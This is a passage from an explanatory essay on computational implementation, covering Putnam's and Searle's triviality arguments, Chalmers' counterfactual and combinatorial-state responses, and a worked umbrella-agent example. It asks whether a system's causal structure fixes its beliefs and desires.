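# Do causal and counterfactual constraints on implementation fix a brain's beliefs and desires?

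## The question and a small agent to test it on

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. A pocket calculator implements addition, and a laptop implements whatever program it is running. Many researchers who study the mind accept the computational theory of cognition, on which brains implement computations too, and these computations explain what people do. Beliefs and desires would then be parts of these computations, or patterns in them.

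Does a brain's complete causal structure, including everything the brain would do in circumstances that never arise, fix which of its parts are beliefs and which are desires? The literature on implementation developed in response to a different problem. Around 1990, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that nearly every physical object implements nearly every computation, and their critics have looked for definitions of implementation strict enough to exclude rocks and walls. Whether those definitions also pick out a brain's beliefs and desires is a separate question.

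### Mappings, automata and counterfactuals

Mathematicians define computations without mentioning any machinery. This raises the question of how a physical system can perform a computation that is defined only formally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the "problem of computational implementation."

The simplest formalism is the finite-state automaton (FSA), an abstract machine with a finite list of unstructured states and rules for moving between them. A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile, a push locks an unlocked one, and a push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked. These rules define the automaton. Its states have no inner parts, and renaming them "1" and "2" would not change the machine.

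A real turnstile, by contrast, has indefinitely many exact physical conditions. Connecting it with the table requires an implementation mapping, which assigns each physical state of a system to a state of an abstract computation. Here every condition in which the bolt blocks the arm is assigned to "locked", whatever the temperature of the metal or the wear on the spring. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) says that a system implements an automaton if some mapping f meets a condition for every rule in the table. Write a rule as (I, S) → (S′, O) to mean that input I in state S leads to state S′ and output O. Whenever the system is in a physical state that f assigns to S and receives an input that f assigns to I, this must cause it to enter a state that f assigns to S′ and produce an output that f assigns to O.

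The important words are "every" and "cause", as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just as an automaton that only alternates between 0 and 1 would. If implementation required only that the actual sequence of states match, the rock would be computing.

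The rock lacks the right counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. The sun warmed the rock from temperature T to T+1, but in the evening a rock at T would cool down, so it is false that the rock would go to T+1 whenever it was at T. By contrast, even if nobody pushes on the turnstile today while it is locked, it is still true that it would have stayed locked if somebody had. Counterfactual support is the requirement that a system would make the right transition from every state and input, including those that never occur.

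### Beliefs, desires and a planner

The other vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field as being about beliefs and desires as much as choice. Its central formula, set out in the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives an act's expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability given the act, then adds up the products. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists often read the probability as the agent's degree of belief and typically read the utility as a measure of what the agent prefers.

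Real agents do not always follow the recommendation, so describing one requires a planner as well as beliefs and desires. The planner is the part or rule that turns beliefs and desires into choices, rationally or not. A belief–desire decomposition divides an agent into these three items. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) introduced the term "planner" in a simpler version of this decomposition. There, a reward function R scores actions in situations and plays the part of desires, a policy π lists what the agent would do in every situation, and a planner p turns R into π. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy when p(R) = π. This notation has no separate place for beliefs, so an agent's false beliefs have to go into the planner along with its biases. If beliefs matter in their own right, the planner needs two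 inputs, and the condition becomes p(beliefs, desires) = π.

A policy specifies what an agent would do even in situations that never arise, so it already includes counterfactual information. But it doesn't describe how the agent works inside. Someone who also knows this knows much more about the agent, and might reasonably expect the extra knowledge to show which decomposition is right.

### Three questions

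Theories of physical computation have usually tried to answer two questions, which the draft paper *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) states separately. The first is what distinguishes laptops and calculators, which compute, from rocks and tables, which do not. The second is what distinguishes a laptop that is computing dot products from one that is computing Fourier transforms. Philosophers do confuse these questions. A conference abstract, *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories*, attributes part of the confusion to the arguments about triviality, since a definition can be too lax about whether a thing computes or, separately, about which computation it performs.

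A further question, the labelling question, is which parts of a given computation are beliefs, which are desires, and which part is the planner. A labelling assigns those names, together with contents such as "it will rain", to parts of a computation already identified.

Establishing that a brain computes something non-trivial does not single out one computation. The qualifier "non-trivial" is needed because, as Chalmers points out, every system implements an automaton with only one state. Chalmers also accepts that a brain probably implements many automata at once, depending on the part and the level of detail under study, and holds that each of these descriptions is objectively true of it. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, treats such simultaneous implementation as a separate problem that remains even after the reply to Putnam.

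Selecting one automaton that a system implements also doesn't determine which of its components are beliefs or desires. The definition of implementation refers to states, inputs, outputs and transitions, but not to beliefs. If an engineer renamed every state in the table, the same physical system would implement the renamed automaton under the same mapping, with the same causes and counterfactuals. There may still be good reasons for calling one component a belief and another a desire, but they have to come from an account of what beliefs and desires are, which a theory of implementation need not include.

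Armstrong and Mindermann have a poker example in which looking inside the agent helps somewhat. Alice's two kings and the cards on the table give her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she stays in and the better hand takes the money. Two explanations fit her choice equally well. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his manner that he has the tens.

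We might tell them apart by inspecting her algorithm. In one version, the program computes a number called P_win from the cards and calls if the number is above 0.5. In the other, it computes P_win from Bob's behaviour and calls if the number is below 0.5. The first looks like a program for winning money and the second like a program for losing it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this inspection works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. The causal structure shows that the second program uses Bob's behaviour and ignores the cards, but it does not show on its own that P_win is Alice's chance of winning. If we read P_win as Bob's chance of winning, the second program belongs to a player who wants the money and thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff.

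### What hangs on the labels

A programmer can often say what the variables in a computer program were for. Several research programmes hope to learn what people want by examining the brain, which comes with no such explanation.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, survey ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and neural recordings, then build the desirable ones into AI systems and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. They suggest that brain data could ease two known problems with inferring rewards from behaviour: many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the inference depends on assumptions about how rational the agent is.

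One of their methods uses dopamine neurons, which change their firing when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. In the standard learning model, this signal is an error, equal to the reward just received, plus the value now expected from the future, minus the value expected a moment before. An experimenter who can measure the error and both expected values can therefore calculate the reward. But to use this method to identify the reward, the experimenter must already know which neural quantities are expectations and which is the error.

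Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that existing data identify the brain's objectives poorly. In one study they cite, a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain responses to English podcasts equally well. Better experiments might distinguish between those two. Even perfect experiments would leave the labelling question open, because it concerns what to call the components after all measurements are complete.

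More recent proposals use the brain more directly. Donoso (2026), writing from a neurotechnology company in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training large AI models on brain recordings, partly to align them better with human values. Donoso argues that speech and action are only a projection of brain activity, so recordings could contain information about valuation that behaviour leaves out. That may well be right, but it would still leave open which of the additional signals are valuations. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) reports a small working case in which classifiers sorted recordings of electrical activity at the scalp into "satisfied" and "unsatisfied", with the frontal region contributing most. These classifiers learn from recordings that already carry the two labels, so they are useful for finding the neural signature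 of a state, but only after somebody has named that state.

### The umbrella agent

Brains are too complicated to test these ideas on, so we will use an agent small enough to inspect completely. It decides whether to take an umbrella. It has a comparator and two registers, which are memory units that hold numbers.

Register A holds two numbers, 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry. Register B holds a number for each action in each state of the weather:

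| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 |

The comparator multiplies each entry in B by the matching entry in A, adds the products along each row, and picks the action with the larger total:

- Take: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 1.8 + 2.8 = 4.6
- Leave: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 0 + 5.6 = 5.6

The agent leaves the umbrella at home.

It also has a sensor for dark clouds and a small updating circuit. The circuit stores two likelihoods: 0.9, the probability of dark clouds if it is going to rain, and 0.3, their probability if the day will stay dry. When the sensor detects dark clouds, the circuit multiplies each entry in A by its likelihood, which gives 0.27 and 0.21. These add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that total makes them sum to one again. Register A now holds 0.5625 for rain and 0.4375 for dry. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities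 in the light of evidence. Register B stays as it was, and the comparator runs again:

- Take: 0.5625 × 6 + 0.4375 × 4 = 3.375 + 1.75 = 5.125
- Leave: 0.5625 × 0 + 0.4375 × 8 = 3.5

This time the agent takes the umbrella, because the clouds have raised the rain entry in A above 0.4, the value at which the two totals are equal given these entries in B. The agent's choice depends on the sizes of the numbers in B as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility gives an umbrella example in which two sets of utilities rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices.

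On the ordinary reading, register A holds the agent's beliefs. The agent is 30 per cent confident of rain at first and a little over 56 per cent confident after seeing the clouds. The stored likelihoods are also beliefs, about how clouds relate to rain. Register B holds the agent's desires. It most wants to be out on a dry day with its hands free, and least wants to be caught in the rain without cover. The comparator is the planner, and it is perfectly rational because it maximises expected utility. This reading is natural because the numbers in A behave as probabilities should and respond to evidence, while those in B stay fixed and make some outcomes count for more than others.

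The agent also easily meets the definition of implementation. If its registers store four decimal places, it has a finite number of states, so there is an automaton that describes it, and its circuits would make the right transition from any of those states. An engineer could confirm all of this with a voltmeter, without mentioning beliefs or desires. The ordinary reading adds beliefs and desires to the description of the circuits, but other decompositions assign different beliefs, different desires or a different planner to the same registers and yield the same choices.

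## Putnam's and Searle's arguments that implementation is trivial

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "simple mapping account" for the view that a physical system implements a computation if its actual sequence of states matches the computation's. On this view, the rock in the morning sun counts as computing. A triviality argument aims to show that such matches are so easy to find that the account rules out almost nothing as an implementation.

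In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) recounts an early example that the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised at a conference in the 1970s. Hinckfuss proposed that, under a suitable classification of its states, a bucket of water standing in the sun implements the functional organisation of a human being, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among a person's inner states. The bucket contains so many moving molecules that some of their motions might well match the pattern in a brain, at least for a moment. The example relies on the number of molecules and gives no method for finding the match, though Putnam supplied one a decade later.

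### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam tries to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." "Realization" is his word for implementation, and an open system is one that outside influences can reach. The proof covers automata that have no inputs or outputs, in which each state has exactly one successor, so the starting state determines every later state.

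Putnam's proof relies on two physical principles. The more important one is his assumption that an ordinary system is in a different maximal state at every moment, because nothing shields it from the light and gravity of natural clocks. A maximal state specifies a system's physical make-up in perfect detail. The other principle is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary continuously, except at isolated points.

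Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps the automaton runs ABABABA. Putnam divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. He calls the collection of all maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute s₁, and does the same for the other minutes up to s₇. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so the rock is always in exactly one of the seven. Since no maximal state recurs, the collections do not overlap.

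He then groups them so that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock's history from noon onwards matches the automaton's run. The last column of this table adds a different automaton, in which P leads to Q, Q leads to R, and R leads back to Q.

| Interval | Rock | Alternating automaton | Three-state automaton |
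|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | A | P |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | B | Q |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | A | R |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | B | Q |
| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | A | R |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | B | Q |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | A | R |

For the second automaton, we assign s₁ to P, the even intervals to Q, and the remaining odd intervals to R. The same procedure works for any automaton without inputs. We write out its run, pair each step with an interval, and group the intervals paired with the same state of the automaton. For a longer run, we use shorter intervals. The proof relies on just one fact about the rock, that it is in a new physical state in each interval, so no physical state is paired with two steps.

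Putnam also wants state a to cause state b, not merely to precede it. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in state a and what the conditions at its boundary are at that instant. Using continuity, the being could work out which maximal state the rock is in. If it also knew the later boundary conditions, it could use the laws of nature to work out how the rock goes on to reach state b. Chalmers argues that the proof fails at this step, and that it also fails because it ignores the transitions an automaton would make outside the actual run.

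Other critics complain that states a and b are unnatural, since each lumps together minutes that have nothing physical in common. That is true, but the turnstile's "locked" state also groups countless different conditions of metal and spring. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude Putnam's. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out the collections, and a rock that entered one of the maximal states in s₁ at midnight would be in state a then too. The principle that nothing repeats itself could perhaps fail if signals from several sources cancelled out and left a system running in a cycle. Chalmers accepts the principle anyway, because a theorem about every system that doesn't repeat itself would be worrying enough.

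### Systems with inputs and outputs

Agents respond to what happens around them, so an automaton that describes one needs inputs and outputs. Putnam accepts that his theorem doesn't apply directly to such automata. We can group a rock's internal states however we like, but we can't simply declare that the rock has received a coin or picked up an umbrella.

He therefore argues for the narrower claim that a physical system realises every automaton that shares its input–output behaviour. The construction is much as before. We map the system's first internal state to the automaton's starting state, and each later one to the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. We then group the physical states in the same way as before. The outputs match because we assumed that the system and the automaton have the same input–output behaviour.

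Chalmers uses a pair of machines to illustrate how much this would allow. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the answer. The two have the same input–output behaviour, so on Putnam's result anything that implements the first also implements the second, and a device that only prints zeros would be testing for primes.

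The result threatens functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among a system's inputs, outputs and other inner states. Much of functionalism's appeal lay in its contrast with behaviourism, which holds that having a mind consists only in being disposed to behave in certain ways. According to functionalism, two people could behave alike in all circumstances and still differ mentally because of what went on inside them. But if the right behaviour is enough to realise any automaton with that behaviour, the inner roles add no further condition for having a mental state. Putnam, who had proposed a computational version of functionalism in the 1960s, concludes that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism".

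Shagrir notes that the outcome depends on what counts as an input or an output. If any physical event with the right place in the mapping counts, inputs and outputs are as easy to assign as internal states, and almost everything again implements everything. If they have to be particular physical or biological events, a brain differs from a rock only in its behaviour. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith poses the same dilemma in his 2009 article on triviality arguments. According to the summary on his *Online Papers* page, functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour.

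Chalmers gives another argument for behaviourism, which Putnam doesn't mention. He starts from a theorem of automata theory that any two finite-state automata with the same input–output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. He adds a plausible principle about minds. If a system implements both a simple automaton and a more elaborate one that contains it, and either would produce the system's behaviour, then the system's mental properties come from the simple one alone. It follows that any two systems with the same behaviour are mentally alike. This argument doesn't depend on odd groupings of physical states. To resist it, a functionalist has to give up either the principle or the idea that finite-state automata are the right description of a mind.

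### Why behaviour matters more than the rock

Suppose we replace the umbrella agent with a switch that takes the umbrella when dark clouds trip its sensor and otherwise leaves it at home. For a single morning's decision, the switch does exactly what the agent does. It has no registers and does no arithmetic, but its metal still passes through a series of different total states. Putnam's method can assign the first of these to the automaton state in which register A holds 0.3 and 0.7, the next to the state in which it holds 0.5625 and 0.4375, and the one after that to the state in which the comparator's totals are 5.125 and 3.5. The switch would then be calculating expected utilities, and if that calculation is what makes the agent 56 per cent confident of rain, the switch would be 56 per cent confident too.

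Someone interested in beliefs and desires could set the first theorem aside, since few people want to know what a rock believes. The second theorem is harder to ignore. Rival decompositions of an agent all yield the same policy π, so any hope of choosing among them depends on the agent's internal workings.

We could write a separate automaton for each way of decomposing a policy π into desires and a planner. One would describe an agent that wants to stay dry and plans well, and others would describe agents with different desires and planners. If Putnam is right, any system with policy π implements all of these automata, so examining a brain's internals would be no more informative than observing its behaviour. If a neuroscientist found that a brain implements the first automaton, that finding would not be evidence against the others, because the brain's behaviour already guarantees that it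 implements them too.

### Searle's wall and the role of the observer

Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He wrote that the wall behind him was implementing Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

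In the address, Searle's general claim is weaker than his example. He claims that for any program, some sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. Almost everyone would agree, since a computer is such an object. Shagrir quotes a stronger version from Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, on which any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. That would make implementation trivial.

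Searle proves neither version. The philosopher Jack Copeland proved the stronger one in 1996, though he took the result as a reason to reject the notion of implementation behind it. As Shagrir explains, Copeland showed that if an object has enough distinguishable parts, we can label them so that the object fits the specification of any machine running any algorithm. The labelling may place a register in one part of the wall at one moment and in another part at the next. Copeland's proof therefore uses an object's parts, whereas Putnam's uses only its total states. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, reports that Copeland considered the theorem essentially the same as an objection to Bertrand Russell that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928. Newman argued that any large enough collection of things can be arranged to have any structure. Researchers have more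 recently proved a related theorem about neural networks.

Searle has a second, separate argument, which he considers deeper. Engineers define a carburettor by the physical effect it produces, which limits what it can be made of. They define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s to its states, so in principle one could be made of trained pigeons. Searle infers that a state is a 0 or a 1 only relative to someone who treats it as one, unlike a physical property such as mass. He concludes that nobody could discover that a brain is a computer in the way anatomists discovered that the heart is a pump.

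Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations among program states, could probably rule out the claim that walls run Wordstar. He thinks it would not answer this second argument, because a person would still have to assign the 0s and 1s.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, accepts only part of this argument. Preston argues that a device can compute without being observed, just as a chair is still a chair when nobody looks at it. Nor must a property depend on people because physicists don't study it, since hearts pumped blood before anyone took an interest in them. But Preston accepts that a device computes only if somebody has decided which voltage stands for 0 and which for 1, and that the opposite choice would have worked just as well. Whether anyone made that decision is a historical fact, like whether a central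 bank issued a certain note. An engineer made such decisions about register A in the umbrella agent, but nobody has made them for a brain, so Preston concludes that calling a brain a computer extends the concept to a new kind of case.

This result is much weaker than triviality. An arbitrary choice between two ways of reading a voltage doesn't turn a wall into a word processor, and Searle later denied that any piece of circuitry could serve as a given logic gate. Neither philosopher concludes that beliefs are a fiction. Searle holds that minds have their contents intrinsically, and he objects to computation because he thinks it can't account for this. Putnam argues in the main part of his book that working out what someone's words mean involves interpreting their beliefs as a whole, and that no program could define what makes such an interpretation correct.

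### What a bare mapping cannot do

The arguments differ in scope and in how well they are supported. Hinckfuss's example concerns a single bucket, which might match a human being, but only briefly and by luck. Searle claims that every object above a certain complexity implements any program, but he gives no argument for this. Putnam proves his theorem for almost any object, but it covers only automata without inputs, which nobody would propose as a model of the mind. His second result covers automata that might be such a model, but it applies only to systems that already behave as the automaton does.

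Both arguments assume that a system implements an automaton whenever some mapping preserves the automaton's structure, an assumption Shagrir makes explicit. If such a mapping always exists, we must either drop this assumption or accept that every system implements every automaton.

Schweizer is willing to accept that implementation is trivial. To conclude that a bucket of water has a mind, he argues, we must also assume that implementing the right computation is sufficient for having one, and he sees no reason to believe that. No other science has a comparable rule. Geologists, for example, have no simple condition that makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate. A psychologist should begin with the capacities that need explaining, such as learning a language or planning a journey, and a bucket has none of them. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, also argues that implementation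 could remain useful even if every system implemented every computation, provided that what we ascribe to a system depends on the context in which we ascribe it.

These replies may well be enough to defend cognitive science against the bucket example. They help less with the umbrella switch, which does behave as the agent does. Most people would say that the agent weighs probabilities against utilities and the switch does not, citing the registers and the comparator. The simple mapping account allows no such difference, because it counts the switch as implementing the agent's automaton too. So if Putnam's second result is sound, a bare mapping is not sufficient for implementation in any sense that depends on how a system works inside.

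## Counterfactual support and combinatorial-state automata

Putnam's mapping matches one stretch of a rock's actual history but doesn't support counterfactuals. Chalmers states the requirement of counterfactual support as a set of strong conditionals, one for each rule in the automaton's table. For a rule that leads from P to Q, the conditional is that if the system were in a state that maps to P, it would go into a state that maps to Q. This has to hold however the system reached the first state, except perhaps in extraordinary surroundings.

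A strong conditional concerns what the rock would do in state c, whether or not it ever gets there. The "if … then" of elementary logic is much weaker, because "if the rock is in state c, it goes into state d" counts as true when the rock is never in c. On that reading, a mapping could satisfy any number of rules by pairing them with physical conditions that never occur.

### Two ways in which the rock fails

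The first problem is that even the transitions the rock does make are fragile, because they depend on the same outside influences that keep it from repeating a state. Had conditions around the rock been slightly different at 12:01, it might have gone from state a into some third state instead of b. Putnam's calculating being can predict b only because it knows everything that will reach the rock during the following minute. Chalmers objects that the being isn't entitled to this information, because state a, together with the laws of nature and perhaps the conditions at that time, must be enough to bring about b.

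The second failure concerns transitions that the rock never makes. Suppose we add two states to the alternating automaton, so that A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's method assigns no physical states to them. We could assign them conditions that the rock was never in, but we would have no reason to think that a rock in C's condition would go on to D's. Putnam has reproduced a trace of the automaton, which is the sequence of states it passes through on one run, and many different automata share that trace.

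In the body of his book, Putnam answers a related complaint. On David Lewis's analysis of causation, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a. Whether that is true depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam considers similarity between worlds vaguer than the notion he is trying to explain. Chalmers uses strong conditionals, which require b to follow a in all situations, or perhaps in most, as a law of nature would. He avoids the difficulty because these conditionals don't depend on similarity between worlds.

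### A clock and a dial

Many philosophers thought this settled the matter. In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) points out that Chalmers originally relied only on counterfactuals to block triviality, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012. By 1996, however, Chalmers had found a way to repair Putnam's construction.

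The repair needs two ordinary components, a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that can be in many different states and stays in whichever one we put it in. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock as a dial. He then proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

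For the four-state automaton above, the mapping looks like this:

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |

The clock moves the system down a column, and the dial keeps it in that column. The first column lists the automaton's states starting from A. Since C and D don't appear there, we start a second column at C. A larger automaton might need more columns, but it has a finite number of states, so we can cover them all. If the system were at clock state 1 with its dial at 2, it would go to clock state 2 with its dial still at 2, just as C should lead to D. The same is true of every other entry, so the system satisfies all the strong conditionals. Outside disturbances don't matter because they don't affect the clock. The last row also needs a successor, so the clock must never run out of states. Chalmers doesn't find this especially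 unrealistic, since many physical quantities vary continuously.

He concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. From any starting state, such an automaton can follow only one path, which eventually loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape of somebody's life could follow the same path, but a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

Some people can't see, hear or move, but they still have minds. Chalmers replies that these people do have inputs if we draw the system's boundary further in. Stimulating such a person's optic nerve or visual cortex would change their inner state in interesting ways.

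### Recording the inputs

A clock can't implement an automaton that has inputs. Suppose that state S leads to T after a coin and to U after a push. The clock goes to the same next state either way, and a single physical state can't map to both T and U. Putnam's second construction, for systems that behave as the automaton does, has the same flaw, because it guarantees the right transitions only for the inputs that the system actually received.

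Chalmers repairs this construction as well. He replaces the clock with an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a device that makes a separate mark for each input. We choose a starting state for the automaton, work out which state each sequence of inputs would lead to, and map the record of that sequence to that state. Since no two sequences leave the same record, no physical state has to stand for two states of the automaton. A dial again provides physical states for any automaton states this mapping leaves out. Every system with an input memory and a dial therefore implements every automaton with the right input–output behaviour, and this time it satisfies the strong conditionals.

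The machine that prints only zeros therefore implements the prime-testing automaton once it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers calls the result quite counterintuitive but can't see how to avoid it for finite-state automata. Functionalism would still come close to behaviourism, since any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each had a dial and a record of their inputs.

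The umbrella switch can use the same trick. Suppose it makes a scratch on a metal strip each time its sensor detects dark clouds, and stays thrown after the first detection. Count one detection, with the updating and comparing that follow it in the real agent, as a single step. We can then map the number of scratches to the contents of register A:

| Scratches | Rain entry in A | Dry entry in A | Choice |
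|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Leave |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Take |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Take |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | Take |

If the strip had two scratches and clouds appeared, it would get a third, just as the agent's rain entry would rise from 0.79 to 0.92. The switch would make every transition that the agent could make from its starting values, including those for weather that never comes. It doesn't calculate any probabilities, because we calculated them when we drew up the table.

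Copeland's 1996 definition of computing requires that a labelling support counterfactuals and not be invented after the fact. Campbell and Yang explain in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that the second requirement means we must be able to specify the labelling before the system runs and know that it will work. Our table meets this requirement because we could write it out before the first cloud appeared.

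Another approach avoids having to choose a mapping by deriving the states from the system itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) groups states by their future behaviour, treating two states as one if they would lead to the same outputs whatever inputs followed. This removes the arbitrariness, but it doesn't help distinguish the agent from the switch if their only outputs are choices about the umbrella. Once the agent has seen clouds, it takes the umbrella whatever it sees next, so all the later contents of register A merge into one state. The agent is left with two states, and so is the switch.

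A more natural objection is that the switch would behave the same way without the scratches, so perhaps a state should count only if it affects what the system does. Chalmers is unsure that this would work, because a machine that really tested for primes before printing zero would also have inner states that made no difference to its output, and we wouldn't want to deny that it was testing for primes. He leaves the possibility open and tries a different kind of automaton.

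### States with parts

A finite-state automaton represents the umbrella agent's overall state with a single label, such as "state 17", and doesn't distinguish the agent's registers, updating circuit and comparator. Chalmers thinks this is why such automata are so easy to implement, and he introduces the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) to replace them.

The state of a CSA is a list, or vector, of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each of which can take a finite number of values. Inputs and outputs can be lists as well. Every component has its own rule, which gives its next value from the current values of all the components and the current input:

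S′ⁱ = Fⁱ(S¹, …, Sⁿ; I¹, …, Iᵏ)

Often only a few of the entries in the brackets matter. Each element of the output has a similar rule.

A physical system implements a CSA if two conditions hold:

- We can divide its internal state into parts [s¹, s², …, sⁿ], each in a distinct physical region, and map the physical states of each part to the values of the corresponding component. Similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
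- For every transition ([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ]), if the parts are in states that map to the S values and the system receives inputs that map to the I values, this causes it to enter states that map to the S′ values and produce outputs that map to the O values.

The umbrella agent, for example, has ten components: two numbers in register A, four in register B, two likelihoods in the updating circuit and two totals in the comparator. The rule for the "take" total uses only four of these, the two entries in A and the two in the top row of B. The rule for each entry in B keeps it unchanged. An engineer could put new numbers into A without changing B, and the comparator would calculate the totals for that combination. Even if each component could hold only ten values, there would be ten billion combinations, and the strong conditionals cover every one.

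The scratched strip can't do this because it is one object in one region and can't supply ten separate parts. An engineer also couldn't use it to combine the A entries for one scratch with the totals for none.

A CSA with a finite number of components can't calculate anything that a finite-state automaton can't, because a finite-state automaton with one state for each combination of the components' values can simulate it. The two differ in what it takes to implement them. Chalmers also thinks that a CSA needs no inputs to escape Putnam's argument, because its parts already interact in complicated ways. This gives him a second answer about people whose senses don't work, which is that their neurons would still respond to changes in other neurons.

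Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, disputes that last point, suggesting that CSAs with finitely many components and no inputs have trivial implementations much like those CSAs were meant to exclude. If so, Chalmers must rely on his first answer and count signals inside the nervous system as inputs. This is a small concession, since nobody proposes to describe an ordinary brain without inputs.

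### Why the parts must be separate

Without the requirement of distinct regions, the conditions for implementing a CSA would reduce to those for implementing the corresponding finite-state automaton. A wheel and a counter illustrate why. The wheel has four positions, turns one notch at each step, and returns to the start after the fourth. The counter has two binary digits. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes whenever the right one is 1, so the counter runs 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00.

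| Wheel position | Left digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Let "the left digit is 1" mean that the wheel is at position 3 or 4, and let "the right digit is 1" mean that it is at position 2 or 4. The wheel then satisfies every transition of the counter and every strong conditional. Yet both statements about digits describe the position of one object, so the wheel doesn't contain two digits that act on each other.

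Chalmers shows that the same procedure works for any CSA. If a system implements the corresponding finite-state automaton, we can say that a component has a given value whenever the whole system is in any state that maps to a combination with that value. Sprevak illustrates this by encoding a list of values as a product of prime powers, with 2 raised to the first value, 3 to the second, 5 to the third, and so on. The list [2, 1] becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12, and factorising 12 recovers the list. If we can define components by states of the whole system in this way, CSAs and finite-state automata are notational variants, and the input-memory construction applies to both.

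Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, describes an extreme case of this, a computer called the Number Mapper. It has three registers and an enormous table. One register holds a number for everything a person is perceiving, and another holds a number for the total state of the person's brain. At each step, the machine looks up this pair in the table and finds two new numbers, one for the next brain state and one for the resulting behaviour. We can define each neuron's state in terms of the brain-state number, so the Number Mapper has the organisation of a human brain under some interpretation. But it has no separate part for any neuron, so it fails the distinct-region condition.

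### The false implementations that survive

Suppose we give the umbrella switch ten strips instead of one, each in its own place, and let every strip record every reading of the sensor. This meets the requirement of distinct regions, and on any actual run the strips will match the agent's ten components. But the match fails when we recombine their states. If we wipe the strips for register A after a cloudy reading, A again counts as holding 0.3 and 0.7. With those values, the real comparator would next produce totals of 4.6 and 5.6. The strips for the totals still hold the record of clouds, so under the mapping the totals remain 5.125 and 3.5.

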